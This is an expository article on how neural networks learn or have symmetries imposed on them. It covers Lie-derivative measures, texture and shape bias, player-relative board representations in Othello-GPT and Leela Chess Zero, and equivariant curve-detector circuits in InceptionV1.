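*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* measures how quickly equivariance fails as a transformation begins. For an output that should be invariant, this is the output's rate of change. If rotating a picture by one degree lowers the score for "dog" from 0.90 to 0.88, the rate is about −0.02 per degree. If the output is also a picture, the method rotates it back before comparing it with the output for the unrotated input.

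The chain rule splits this error into one contribution from each layer, which is the error the layer introduces multiplied by how much the later layers magnify or shrink it. This calculation traced much of the error to aliasing. When a layer shrinks its maps, some details become too fine for the new grid and turn into false, coarser patterns that don't move correctly when the picture moves. Steps like ReLU also cause aliasing, because they create new fine detail. In ViTs, the largest contribution came from cutting the picture into patches.

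Aliasing can break the shift equivariance that tied weights are supposed to guarantee in convolutional networks. A test that shifts images only by whole pixels can miss much of the problem.

The two lines of research seem to disagree about model size. The Lie derivative study found that larger models were more equivariant, whereas *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) found that reducing a model's capacity increased learned equivariance. This may be because they measured different things. The Lie derivative study compared large and small models by their final output, while Bruintjes and colleagues' work grew out of a study of intermediate layers. That earlier study, *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022), found that accuracy was related mostly to equivariance in the final layer.

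### Does a symmetric network need symmetric layers?

In the earlier example of a network that adds the brightness of a picture's two halves, the first stage is equivariant to a flip but not invariant, because the flip swaps the two values. This raises the question of whether every layer of a symmetric network must be at least equivariant.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that a network can be invariant to a symmetry even if not all of its layers are equivariant. Their example takes a pair of numbers (a, b). The first layer keeps a and ignores b, and the second multiplies the result by zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the numbers doesn't change it. But the first layer outputs a for one order and b for the other, and b can't be computed from a, so that layer is not equivariant.

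This example is rather artificial, because the first layer has no effect on the output. Setting its weights to zero would make every layer equivariant without changing what the network computes. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that, apart from such inactive neurons, the layers must be equivariant if the network is identifiable, meaning that any other weights computing the same function differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons.

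In outline, the proof starts with a network that is equivariant to mirror flips. Flipping the input, running the network, and flipping the output back therefore gives the same function as the network alone. Rearranging the weights of the first and last layers can absorb the two flips, which gives a second set of weights for the same function. If the network is identifiable, the two sets can differ only by a reordering of neurons or a similar change. Flipping the image changes the activations in exactly this way, so each layer is equivariant.

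Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some networks, including those that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. For deep ReLU networks it is still an open problem, and the theorem also leaves out skip connections, which let activations bypass layers. Many vision networks have both. One difficulty with ReLU is that

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

so a pair of neurons can pass a number on unchanged, as if ReLU were not there.

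Shahverdi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a network's activation function can affect which layers must be examined to detect a symmetry. They trained small networks to reproduce CIFAR-10 images, with an extra penalty if mirrored inputs didn't give mirrored outputs. They then looked for a linear rule to predict the activations for a mirrored input from those for the original. In the tanh network, the rule's typical error was about 3% after the first layer. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the error was 40% after the first layer but fell to 11% when they included the linear part of the second. The two layers handled the symmetry together, so someone who examined only the first could easily have concluded that the symmetry was absent.

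Bökman and Kahl devised a test for the whole network. They flipped all the filters in a trained network, reordered them to match the originals as closely as possible, and averaged the flipped and original weights. If every filter is symmetric or has a mirrored copy in its layer, averaging changes nothing. Otherwise it blends filters that have different functions, and accuracy falls. The table shows their results for VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The second column is the relative difference between the network's outputs for a picture and its mirror image.

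| Training or architecture | Difference between outputs | Accuracy | Relative accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped copies | 41% | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| Flipped copies | 28% | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| Flipped copies and a penalty for unequal outputs | 6% | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| Built-in flip equivariance | 0% | 89.9% | 0.1% |

Ordinary augmentation changed both measures of symmetry only modestly. The explicit penalty had a much larger effect, bringing the network close to the structure a designer would have built in. Nearly all the filters in the network's first layer were symmetric or had a mirror image among the other filters, much like the families of curve detectors in InceptionV1.

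In Motyka's experiments, by contrast, adding a similar penalty did not make the early layers more equivariant. The two studies used different measures, and Bökman and Kahl's test responds to changes anywhere in the network, but these differences may not fully explain why their results disagree.

Bökman and Kahl also tested ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, on ImageNet. Averaging lowered accuracy by 3.8% after one standard training recipe and by 0.5% after the same recipe with the penalty. Accuracy fell by 8% to 17% for four networks trained without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of a picture, including mirror images. Yet three of these four networks had more consistent outputs than either standard network trained with labels. So a network can treat a picture and its mirror image fairly similarly without having mirrored filters throughout. Bökman and Kahl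 have no explanation for this result.

They describe one way such a mismatch can arise. Suppose every picture in a data set contains the same feature facing both left and right. A small network can save neurons by detecting only the left-facing version. A flipped picture still contains a left-facing version, so the network is invariant to flips on that data set. But it has no detector for the right-facing version, so flipping a picture that contains only that version would change the network's output.

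### Which cues does a network use?

Augmentation can also change which properties of a picture influence a network's answer. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a test of whether networks classify by shape or by texture. They used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet usually answered "elephant", while people usually answered "knife".

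Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that augmentation was partly responsible for texture bias. Standard training uses random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the picture. Hermann and colleagues suspected that crops often cut through an object's outline but leave its texture intact, which makes texture the more reliable cue. They measured shape bias, the percentage of shape matches among answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

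| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Center crops | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Random crops and quarter-turns | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| Random crops and color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Random crops and noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| Larger crops, color distortion, blur and noise, with longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Quarter-turns are the only transformations in the table that form a symmetry group, and they had practically no effect on shape bias. The augmentations that did affect it remove or disturb information. Random cropping is one of these, and in Motyka's experiments it also made networks more equivariant to shifts. An augmentation can therefore strengthen a symmetry and change how much a network relies on each cue, even if the designer intended only one of these effects.

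Later work casts doubt on how strongly networks prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% after they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% when the grid was 6 by 6. The smaller pieces break up parts of objects as well as their overall outlines, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape.

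A modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. The recipe combined stronger augmentation with longer training and other changes, so the improvement can't be credited to augmentation alone. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that some augmentations resemble the shuffling test, so training with them may have helped the network on that test.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ratio like shape bias can mislead. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognizing texture. Worse texture recognition alone doesn't explain the effect of cropping on ResNet-50, since changing from random to center crops raised the share of answers matching the shape from 11.7% to 16.3%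 and lowered the share matching the texture from 48.4% to 41.1%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues built a new test with clearer images and separate scores for shape and texture, and applied it to 32 versions of ResNet-50. With random crops alone, the network showed almost no preference for either cue. Distorting textures and mixing pairs of images during training both moved the preference towards shape. Mixing also made networks more sensitive to both cues, which would not have been visible from the ratio of shape to texture alone. The baseline for all these networks was training with random crops, so the study did not repeat the comparison with center crops.

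The finding that augmentation can shift the balance between texture and shape has therefore held up better than the early claim that networks strongly prefer texture. The size and direction of the shift are harder to predict. In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing*, a 2026 study of near-infrared images from cars, both depended on the architecture and the type of augmentation.

In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) describe a possible mechanism, based on an analysis of how a two-layer convolutional network learns. They find that augmentation changes the relative importance of features, making the network more likely to learn informative ones that it would otherwise struggle to learn. For example, if nearly all the dogs in a data set face left, a network may learn little about the right-facing profile. Adding mirrored copies makes both profiles equally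 common. On this account, augmentation can add features to a network as well as make existing ones more symmetric.

### From a changed arrangement to a changed concept

None of the geometric measures can identify which concept a network has gained or lost. To learn more, He and colleagues checked which clean images moved most when they converted 3% of the training images to gray. In an earlier layer, the images that moved most tended to share simple properties such as bright backgrounds and diagonal edges. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the last layer before classification, where one might hope to find more meaningful concepts.

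Tests of shape and texture can identify a change, but only in cues that the researchers chose in advance. A shape distance can reveal a change that nobody was looking for, without identifying it.

Even when a probe can read a property from a layer, the network may not use it. Hermann and colleagues could extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its classifications reflected. For example, the network could represent the shape of a knife and still classify the image as an elephant.

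## What do board-game networks show about the concepts that form?

Researchers can tell what a network has learned more easily when it plays a board game than when it processes photographs. A short program can work out which piece stands on every square and which moves are legal, so they can check a suspected feature against the right answer in thousands of positions. Vision networks are harder to check this way because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a photograph.

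Two-player games also have a natural symmetry. If the players swap pieces and the turn passes to the other player, the situation is the same except for the players' names. Two well-studied networks handle this symmetry differently. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, with no symmetry imposed, while Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, receives every position from the point of view of the player to move.

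### A network that learned the board from move lists

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then flip to that color, so a disc's current color can depend on many moves made after it was placed.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as D3 and E3, with no board, colors or rules. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Li and colleagues could also read the color of each disc from the network's activations, but only with a nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, did badly.

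In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe with a different set of labels: "mine", "yours" or empty for each square, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. This probe was almost perfect. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) repeated the comparison on the same network with much less training data for the probes.

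| Probe | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues | Accuracy, Garg |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | 98.6% |

An accuracy of 75% may not indicate partial success, because a probe can score nearly that high without detecting any disc's color. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average about 47% of the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colors at random would be right about 73% of the time.

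Garg also calculated how well a predictor could do without the network, using only simple facts about the moves. The most detailed version used who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored whether discs were later turned over, and it reached about 80% accuracy. The linear black/white probe scored lower than this, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of discs turning over. The linear mine/yours probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

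### Color is ownership times turn

A little algebra explains why one linear probe fails and the other succeeds. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let o be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

c = o × t

| To move | Owner | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
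| Black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose a network represents o and t as separate directions. A linear readout of the two has the form αo + βt + δ, and it should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows of the table require

α + β + δ > 0 and −α − β + δ > 0

Adding these gives δ > 0. The two white rows require

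−α + β + δ < 0 and α − β + δ < 0

Adding these gives δ < 0. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so no linear readout recovers color from ownership and turn.

A nonlinear probe, however, can compute the product o × t, because it equals |o + t| − 1 for these values and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value. The high accuracy of the nonlinear black/white probe therefore doesn't show that Othello-GPT computes the colors, since the probe may be doing the multiplication itself.

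A linear black/white probe failed on Othello-GPT, which suggests that the network mostly doesn't represent disc color, at least linearly. If the network had computed color and stored it along a direction of its own, the probe would have worked.

One plausible reason is that ownership lets the network use a single rule for legal moves. A move is legal if it starts a line of "yours" discs that ends in a "mine" disc, whichever player is moving. If the network represented discs as black and white, it would need a separate version of the rule for each player.

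The rules of Othello stay the same when the colors and the turn are swapped, but the data set hardly reflects this symmetry. The training data can't have taught it by showing both versions of a position. If nobody has passed, an even number of discs on the board means that Black is to move. Swapping the colors and the turn keeps the number of discs the same but makes it White's move, so the swapped position can arise only after someone has passed.

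### Does Othello-GPT use ownership?

Nanda and colleagues edited the network's activations to test whether it uses the directions that their probes found. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted.

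Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average because they still fitted the original board. Adding the linear direction reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier, more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

Some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, also fit this account. Some attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switched between odd and even moves from one turn to the next.

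The network probably combines several methods to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But edits to its internal board still changed its predictions as expected in such positions, which suggests it was still using the board too.

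More recent work has looked at how these concepts fit together. The original linear probes use 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with one vector for each square, one for each state (mine, yours or empty), and a matrix B computed from the activations. The score for square s being in state c is

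rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the state. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. Two numbers were enough to describe each state, and they mainly separated empty from occupied squares and "mine" from "yours". Lee and colleagues could also recover the original directions from the new probe, which suggests that "mine" is a single concept that the network reuses all over the board.

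The same vocabulary describes many individual neurons. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used short decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the ownership of the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation. A typical rule might require one square to be empty, the next to be "theirs" and the one after that to be "mine". If the squares were labelled by colour instead of ownership, the tree would first have to split on whose turn it was and then keep a separate rule for each player.

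Singh and colleagues tested the rules by switching off the neurons that detected one pattern that makes a square legal. Away from the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons contribute to the prediction, but in most cases other parts of the network sustained it without them.

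### The same frame in a chess network

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limitation. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 of them on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar network that had learned chess from 16 million human games. Both networks received only move lists. In both, the features that the researchers could interpret usually referred to the player to move, for example "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned".

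Karvonen and colleagues avoided this complication by using only activations from just before White's moves. White is then always the player to move, so "mine" and "white" mean the same thing and a probe defined either way will work. But we can't tell from their scores whether a feature works equally well when Black is to move.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language models on Othello and found further evidence that such models learn to represent the board.

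### Leela starts with the player's view

The input to the chess network Leela already marks which pieces belong to the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn this. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes the input to a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Twelve 8-by-8 grids of zeros and ones represent the pieces, six for the player to move and six for the opponent. When Black is to move, the program also turns the board around, so the mover's pieces always start at the same end. Jenner and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need to learn the symmetry between White and Black.

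When Black is to move, Leela mirrors the board and swaps the colors, then flips the network's move probabilities back, according to a reply to Balaz (2020) in *Input planes for neural network*, a thread on Leela's developer forum. This is canonicalization with a two-element group. A position with Black to move and its color-swapped version with White to move form one orbit, and the network always receives the version with White to move.

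The effect on color is more drastic than in Othello-GPT, where color was hard to read with a linear probe but recoverable with a nonlinear one. A position and its twin are identical in the twelve piece planes, so no probe can recover from those planes which player is White.

A probe might still identify the side to move with better-than-chance accuracy, because White always moves first. White must be to move if every piece is on its starting square, and Black almost certainly is to move if only the opponent has moved a pawn. These clues come from the order of play, not from the rules about how pieces move.

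### One extra plane can undo the guarantee

The flip removes t from the piece planes, but Leela's classic input includes it in a separate plane. *UniMaia* (2026) lists 104 of this format's 112 planes for the current and past positions and eight for other information, including whether Black is to move. The code of lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, fills the side-to-move plane with ones for Black and zeros for White.

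With that plane, the twins no longer have the same input. The network has both o and t and can compute their product, so it can treat White and Black differently if training rewards this. The symmetry holds exactly only if the network ignores the plane, and the design doesn't guarantee that. (Chess engines do sometimes judge equivalent positions differently.)

The other planes have to follow the flip too. *UniMaia* describes the four castling-rights planes as White's and Black's, but lczerolens fills them as the mover's and the opponent's. Only the second arrangement gives twins the same castling planes. An auditor who relied on a written summary could get this wrong, so the code that prepares the input is worth checking.

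*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that flips the board to face the player whose turn it is. Leela uses it to play as strongly as possible, and the Maia-3 networks use it to predict human moves. The Leela version kept the extra information because the existing software required it, and in early experiments the information made no noticeable difference to performance. The network may still use it, since a difference between White and Black could be too small or too rare to affect overall strength.

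Maia-3's input has no such plane. It describes each square with 352 numbers: 96 give the pieces over eight positions, and 256 represent the two players' ratings. As long as the program also orders the ratings by who is to move, a position and its color-swapped version produce identical inputs, so Maia-3 must predict corresponding moves for both.

### The exact flip matters

Two obvious operations turn a chessboard around. Mirroring the ranks moves the first rank to the eighth and keeps every piece on its file. Rotating the board 180 degrees shows it as the player on the far side sees it.

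Mirroring the ranks and swapping the colors preserves the rules of chess. The white king on e1 goes to e8, where the black king starts, and kingside castling stays on the kingside. Rotating the board 180 degrees takes the king from e1 to d8, the black queen's starting square. This exchanges the kingside and queenside, where castling works differently, so the resulting position isn't equivalent.

Suppose the squares have numbers from 0 to 63, starting with a1 = 0 and b1 = 1 and ending with h8 = 63. If r is the row and k the column, both counted from 0, a square's number is 8r + k. The two flips are

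mirrored ranks: 8(7 − r) + k

half-turn: 63 − (8r + k)

For e1, r = 0 and k = 4. The first formula gives 60, which is e8, and the second gives 59, which is d8.

When Jenner and colleagues write that Leela's board is "rotated", they seem to be using the word loosely for mirrored ranks, not a half-turn. The lczerolens code uses the first formula, and both *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) and *Chessformer* describe the board as flipped.

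The difference matters to anyone who looks at activations on particular squares. lczerolens mirrors the ranks by default when it draws activations on a board, but it also offers a half-turn. If a user chose the wrong option with Black to move, activations for g8 would appear on b8, and a feature about an attack on the castled king might seem to be about the queenside.

Early versions of the network in Stockfish, Leela's main rival, did use a half-turn. The Chess Programming Wiki traces this to shogi, or Japanese chess, for which programmers first developed this type of network. Shogi has a 9-by-9 board with the king on the middle file and no castling, so the players have the same options whether the board is rotated by a half-turn or mirrored. In chess, the half-turn made the network handle two left-right versions of many ideas. According to the wiki, the effect on playing strength is unclear.

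Stockfish's network also applies its change of view at a different point. On a programming forum, syzygy explains in *NNUE Question* that the program keeps separate running totals for White and Black, which it can update with little computation after each move. It orders them according to whose turn it is only when it passes them to the first hidden layer. A researcher studying this network would therefore find totals labeled by color before that step and by turn after it.

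### More symmetries than the color swap

Mirroring a chess position from left to right normally changes the game, but not if neither player can still castle. If no pawns are left either, the direction of play no longer matters, so all eight rotations and reflections of the board give equivalent positions. Leela's classic input encodes these equivalent positions differently.

In 2020, Leela Chess Zero's developers added an optional format "allowing board flips and rotations" (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). According to a pre-release note quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, the aim was to make the training data canonical, so that "trivially equivalent" positions don't have different inputs.

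Extra canonicalization can keep a network from having to learn the same endgame several times, but it makes the activations harder to follow through a game. Suppose a program mirrors a position whenever it can to put the mover's king on the right half of the board. When the king crosses the middle, the whole input flips left to right. An analyst following a feature on one input square from move to move would then be looking at a different square of the real board.

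### Concepts inside Leela

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, divided the computations of a later Leela network into sparse features. They named the features from the player's point of view and checked some of them with hand-written rules. One early feature responded to the mover's pawns and another to the opponent's knights, and both matched their rules perfectly in the sample.

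Those two matches are expected, because the input already contains a plane for each. The later features are better evidence of what Leela learned. One responded to squares where the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. The rule used to check it held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active (precision), but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held (recall). Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to features being more specific than the rules used to check them.

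Leela's treatment of future moves also differs between the players. Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents the mover's second move from the current position, and that disturbing the activations on that move's destination square often worsens the network's choice of move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the mover's third and fourth moves. The squares of the opponent's replies had no comparable direct effect unless the mover's moves used the same squares, although probes could read some information about the replies. The pattern varied with the type of position, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that learned priors can override look-ahead in the same network.

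Othello-GPT and Leela differ in too many ways besides symmetry to show that a network forms player-relative concepts whether or not the designer imposes them. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves from random games and had to reconstruct the board, while Leela receives the board and learned to choose strong moves. They also play different games and have different architectures and sizes. The chess network that Karvonen and colleagues studied is a slightly closer comparison to Leela, because it also plays chess but doesn't use Leela's flip. To isolate the effect of the flip, researchers would have to train the same chess network with and without it and compare the features.

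### What this means for a probe

The early Othello result shows how an auditor could miss a representation that a network has. The network represented the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours". The linear probe tested for "black" and "white", the natural categories for a person looking at the board, and its poor score seemed to mean that the network had no linear representation of the board.

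Leela's flip can create a less obvious version of the same problem. Chess players often distinguish bishops that move on light squares from those that move on dark squares. Mirroring the ranks exchanges the two, since a1 is dark and a8 is light. If light is +1 and dark is −1, then

real shade = shade in the input × side to move

with White to move as +1 and Black as −1. This is the Othello equation again. A linear probe for "own light-squared bishop" could fail on a mixture of White's and Black's turns even if the network represents both kinds of bishop perfectly in its own frame.

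A large gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe is one warning sign that a second variable is involved. An auditor who suspects this can train a separate linear probe for each value of that variable. In Othello-GPT, a black/white probe trained only on Black's turns should do about as well as the mine/yours probe, because the black discs are then always "mine". On White's turns, the same probe should get nearly every disc's color wrong, which would show that the missing variable is whose turn it is.

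This test works only if the auditor thinks of the right variable. A sparse autoencoder can find features without being given that variable, but someone still has to interpret them, usually by looking at positions where each feature is active. If White is to move in all those positions, a feature for "my king is pinned" will look exactly like one for "the white king is pinned".

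## Do symmetries make circuits easier to find?

Symmetry can save a researcher work when many parts of a network are transformed copies of one another, because studying one copy gives a good idea of what the others do. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, using InceptionV1, the image classifier with families of curve detectors. They compare recognizing the symmetry to noticing, while reading a program, that the same function appears repeatedly in the code.

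### Families of neurons

Ten curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b respond to the same kind of curve at different angles. Their responses at one position in the picture form a list:

f(x) = (c₁, c₂, …, c₁₀)

If the detectors were evenly spaced at 36 degrees apart, rotating the picture by 36 degrees around that position would move every response one place along the list. The equation for this is f(gx) = g f(x), where g rotates the picture on the left side and shifts the list on the right. The real detectors satisfy it only approximately.

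Neurons in other families differ in the size or color they detect. Circle detectors come in many sizes, usually with the larger ones in later layers. Some neurons respond to one hue surrounded by the opposite hue, and others in the same family respond to different pairs of opposite hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

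Color contrast detectors vary in both hue and angle. One might respond to green on the left and purple on the right. Rotating it by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its two hues, since both put purple on the left and green on the right. A researcher who treated hue and angle as independent would therefore count every detector twice.

Olah and colleagues use "equivariance" loosely. They apply it to long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head, although no simple operation on the picture turns one into the other.

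### Weights that turn with the neurons

The copies would save less work if each had its own unrelated wiring. In InceptionV1, however, the weights between families follow the same symmetry as the neurons. For a neuron a in one layer, a neuron b in the next and a transformation T,

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight between two neurons therefore depends only on how they are related. Because T also moves the neurons' positions, a quarter-turn rotates the whole grid of weights that links two features. A convolutional layer enforces the equation for shifts, and a group convolution also enforces it for other transformations. Training made InceptionV1 satisfy it approximately for rotations, flips and changes of hue.

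In the simplest circuits, only one side has a direction. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth color on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in the layer before mixed3b. In simplified form, a detector for texture on the left computes

(H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left)

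where H measures fine texture and L measures smoothness. If the feathers fill the left half and the background fills the right, H_left and L_right are 1, the other two values are 0, and the result is 2. The mirrored picture gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A detector for texture at the top uses the same H and L, with "top" and "bottom" in place of "left" and "right".

To test whether the network built these detectors from parts that already had a direction, the researchers split the incoming weights into two groups of earlier neurons and each group's spatial arrangement. The same two groups fed all fifteen detectors. One responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and both mostly ignored the patterns' angle. This is an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, because parts that ignore rotation combine into detectors that rotate with the picture. The researchers found similar detectors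 in three other networks, at about the same relative depth.

The reverse kind of circuit, equivariant to invariant, combines color contrast detectors into a center-surround detector, such as one for green surrounded by purple. At each point around the center, it needs a contrast detector whose green side faces inward. To the right of the center, for example, that detector has green on the left and purple on the right. Rotating the picture changes which detectors respond at which points, but their total response stays about the same. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the high-low circuit with inputs and outputs exchanged.

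The network does something similar with dog heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either direction. The network handles the two cases separately before merging them, although it could have ignored the arrangement of eyes, fur and snout.

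In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the neurons on both sides have an orientation. For example, early curve detectors connect to the later ones in mixed3b through 5-by-5 grids of weights. When an early and a later detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in their grid form an arc in the shape of the later detector's curve. At each point on the arc, the early detector provides evidence for a piece of that curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they inhibit the later detector.

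To get the wiring of a later detector a quarter-turn further round, a researcher has to replace each early detector with the one a quarter-turn further round and rotate each grid by the same amount. This pattern is easy to miss in the raw table of weights, but it becomes clear once the researcher sorts the connections by the angle between the two detectors each one joins.

### Counting the saving

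A small version of the curve circuit illustrates how much work symmetry could save. Suppose four early curve detectors, a quarter-turn apart, feed four later ones. Each of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs has a grid of 25 weights, for a total of 400 weights.

If the weights satisfy the equation for quarter-turns, only the angle between the two detectors matters. It can be 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so four grids, or 100 weights, determine the rest. An arc also looks the same when flipped across its own axis. If the weights also have this symmetry, the 90-degree and 270-degree grids are mirror images, and the other two grids each have matching halves. That leaves 25 + 15 + 15 = 55 weights.

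The count of 400 already assumes convolution, which lets each later detector use the same weights at every position. Without it, there would be 784 × 400 weights on a map of 28 by 28 positions, ignoring the edges.

| Symmetries the weights obey | Separate weights to explain |
|---|---|
| None | 313,600 |
| Shifts | 400 |
| Shifts and quarter-turns | 100 |
| Shifts, quarter-turns and flips | 55 |

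When both layers have n orientations, the rotational symmetry reduces the number of grids from n² to n. There is no such reduction for neurons that don't belong to a family.

Shift symmetry accounts for by far the largest drop in the table. Olah and colleagues regard it as one of the biggest and least discussed advantages they have over neuroscientists. A convolutional network needs one neuron for each feature, while a biological visual system may have tens of thousands of copies of that neuron at different positions. They hope the right equivariant architecture could make early vision simpler by another factor of ten.

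The table applies equally to imposed and learned symmetries, but learned ones require more checking. If the designer tied the weights, there are only 100 of them. If the symmetry came from training, the network still has 400 weights, and the researcher must check that the other 300 match the pattern. The match is unlikely to be perfect, partly because a 36-degree turn, unlike a quarter-turn, doesn't map a square grid of weights onto itself.

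### A network with forced rotation

Olah and colleagues also trained a network, loosely modeled on InceptionV1, with rotational symmetry built in. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 reflected something useful about images, similar families should appear in the new network.

In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the researchers found families that detected curves, object boundaries, small bumps and notches, and the direction of fur. All of these families have counterparts in InceptionV1.

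The architecture guaranteed that any feature in the first half of the neurons would have 16 copies, so the copies themselves are not evidence. The features the network learned are informative because nothing forced it to detect curves or fur. Olah and colleagues present this result as a successful prediction, which matters because researchers in this field can easily read too much into pictures of what neurons respond to.

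But they did not measure whether the forced symmetry made the network quicker to understand. They also made no effort to tune the network, so its accuracy on test images was "abysmal". Researchers usually want to interpret networks that work well, and a well-tuned one might have developed other features.

### What one template can miss

In an ordinary network, researchers first have to find the families, because nothing labels one neuron as a rotated copy of another. Olah and colleagues say this took them considerable work. In the study reported in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), for example, the researchers understood the basics of the ten curve detectors at first glance and expected to understand the rest in about a week, but they spent months on it.

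The researchers also relied on the family to save work. One researcher labeled over 800 images by hand to see what made a single curve detector respond, and the team expected the main findings to hold for the other nine. Experiments with rotated photographs and drawn curves tested the whole family and supported this. But nobody repeated the hand labeling for the other nine, so an unusual response in one of them to certain photographs could have gone unnoticed.

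Some families also have missing members. The ten curve detectors leave several gaps in the range of angles, two of them large. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve features that filled several of these gaps and that no single neuron represented. Gorton also decomposed a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. It split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a third that still responded to both angles. This third feature became weaker as Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time. These are selected examples, not a systematic survey, but they suggest that a family may be more complete than it appears from individual neurons.

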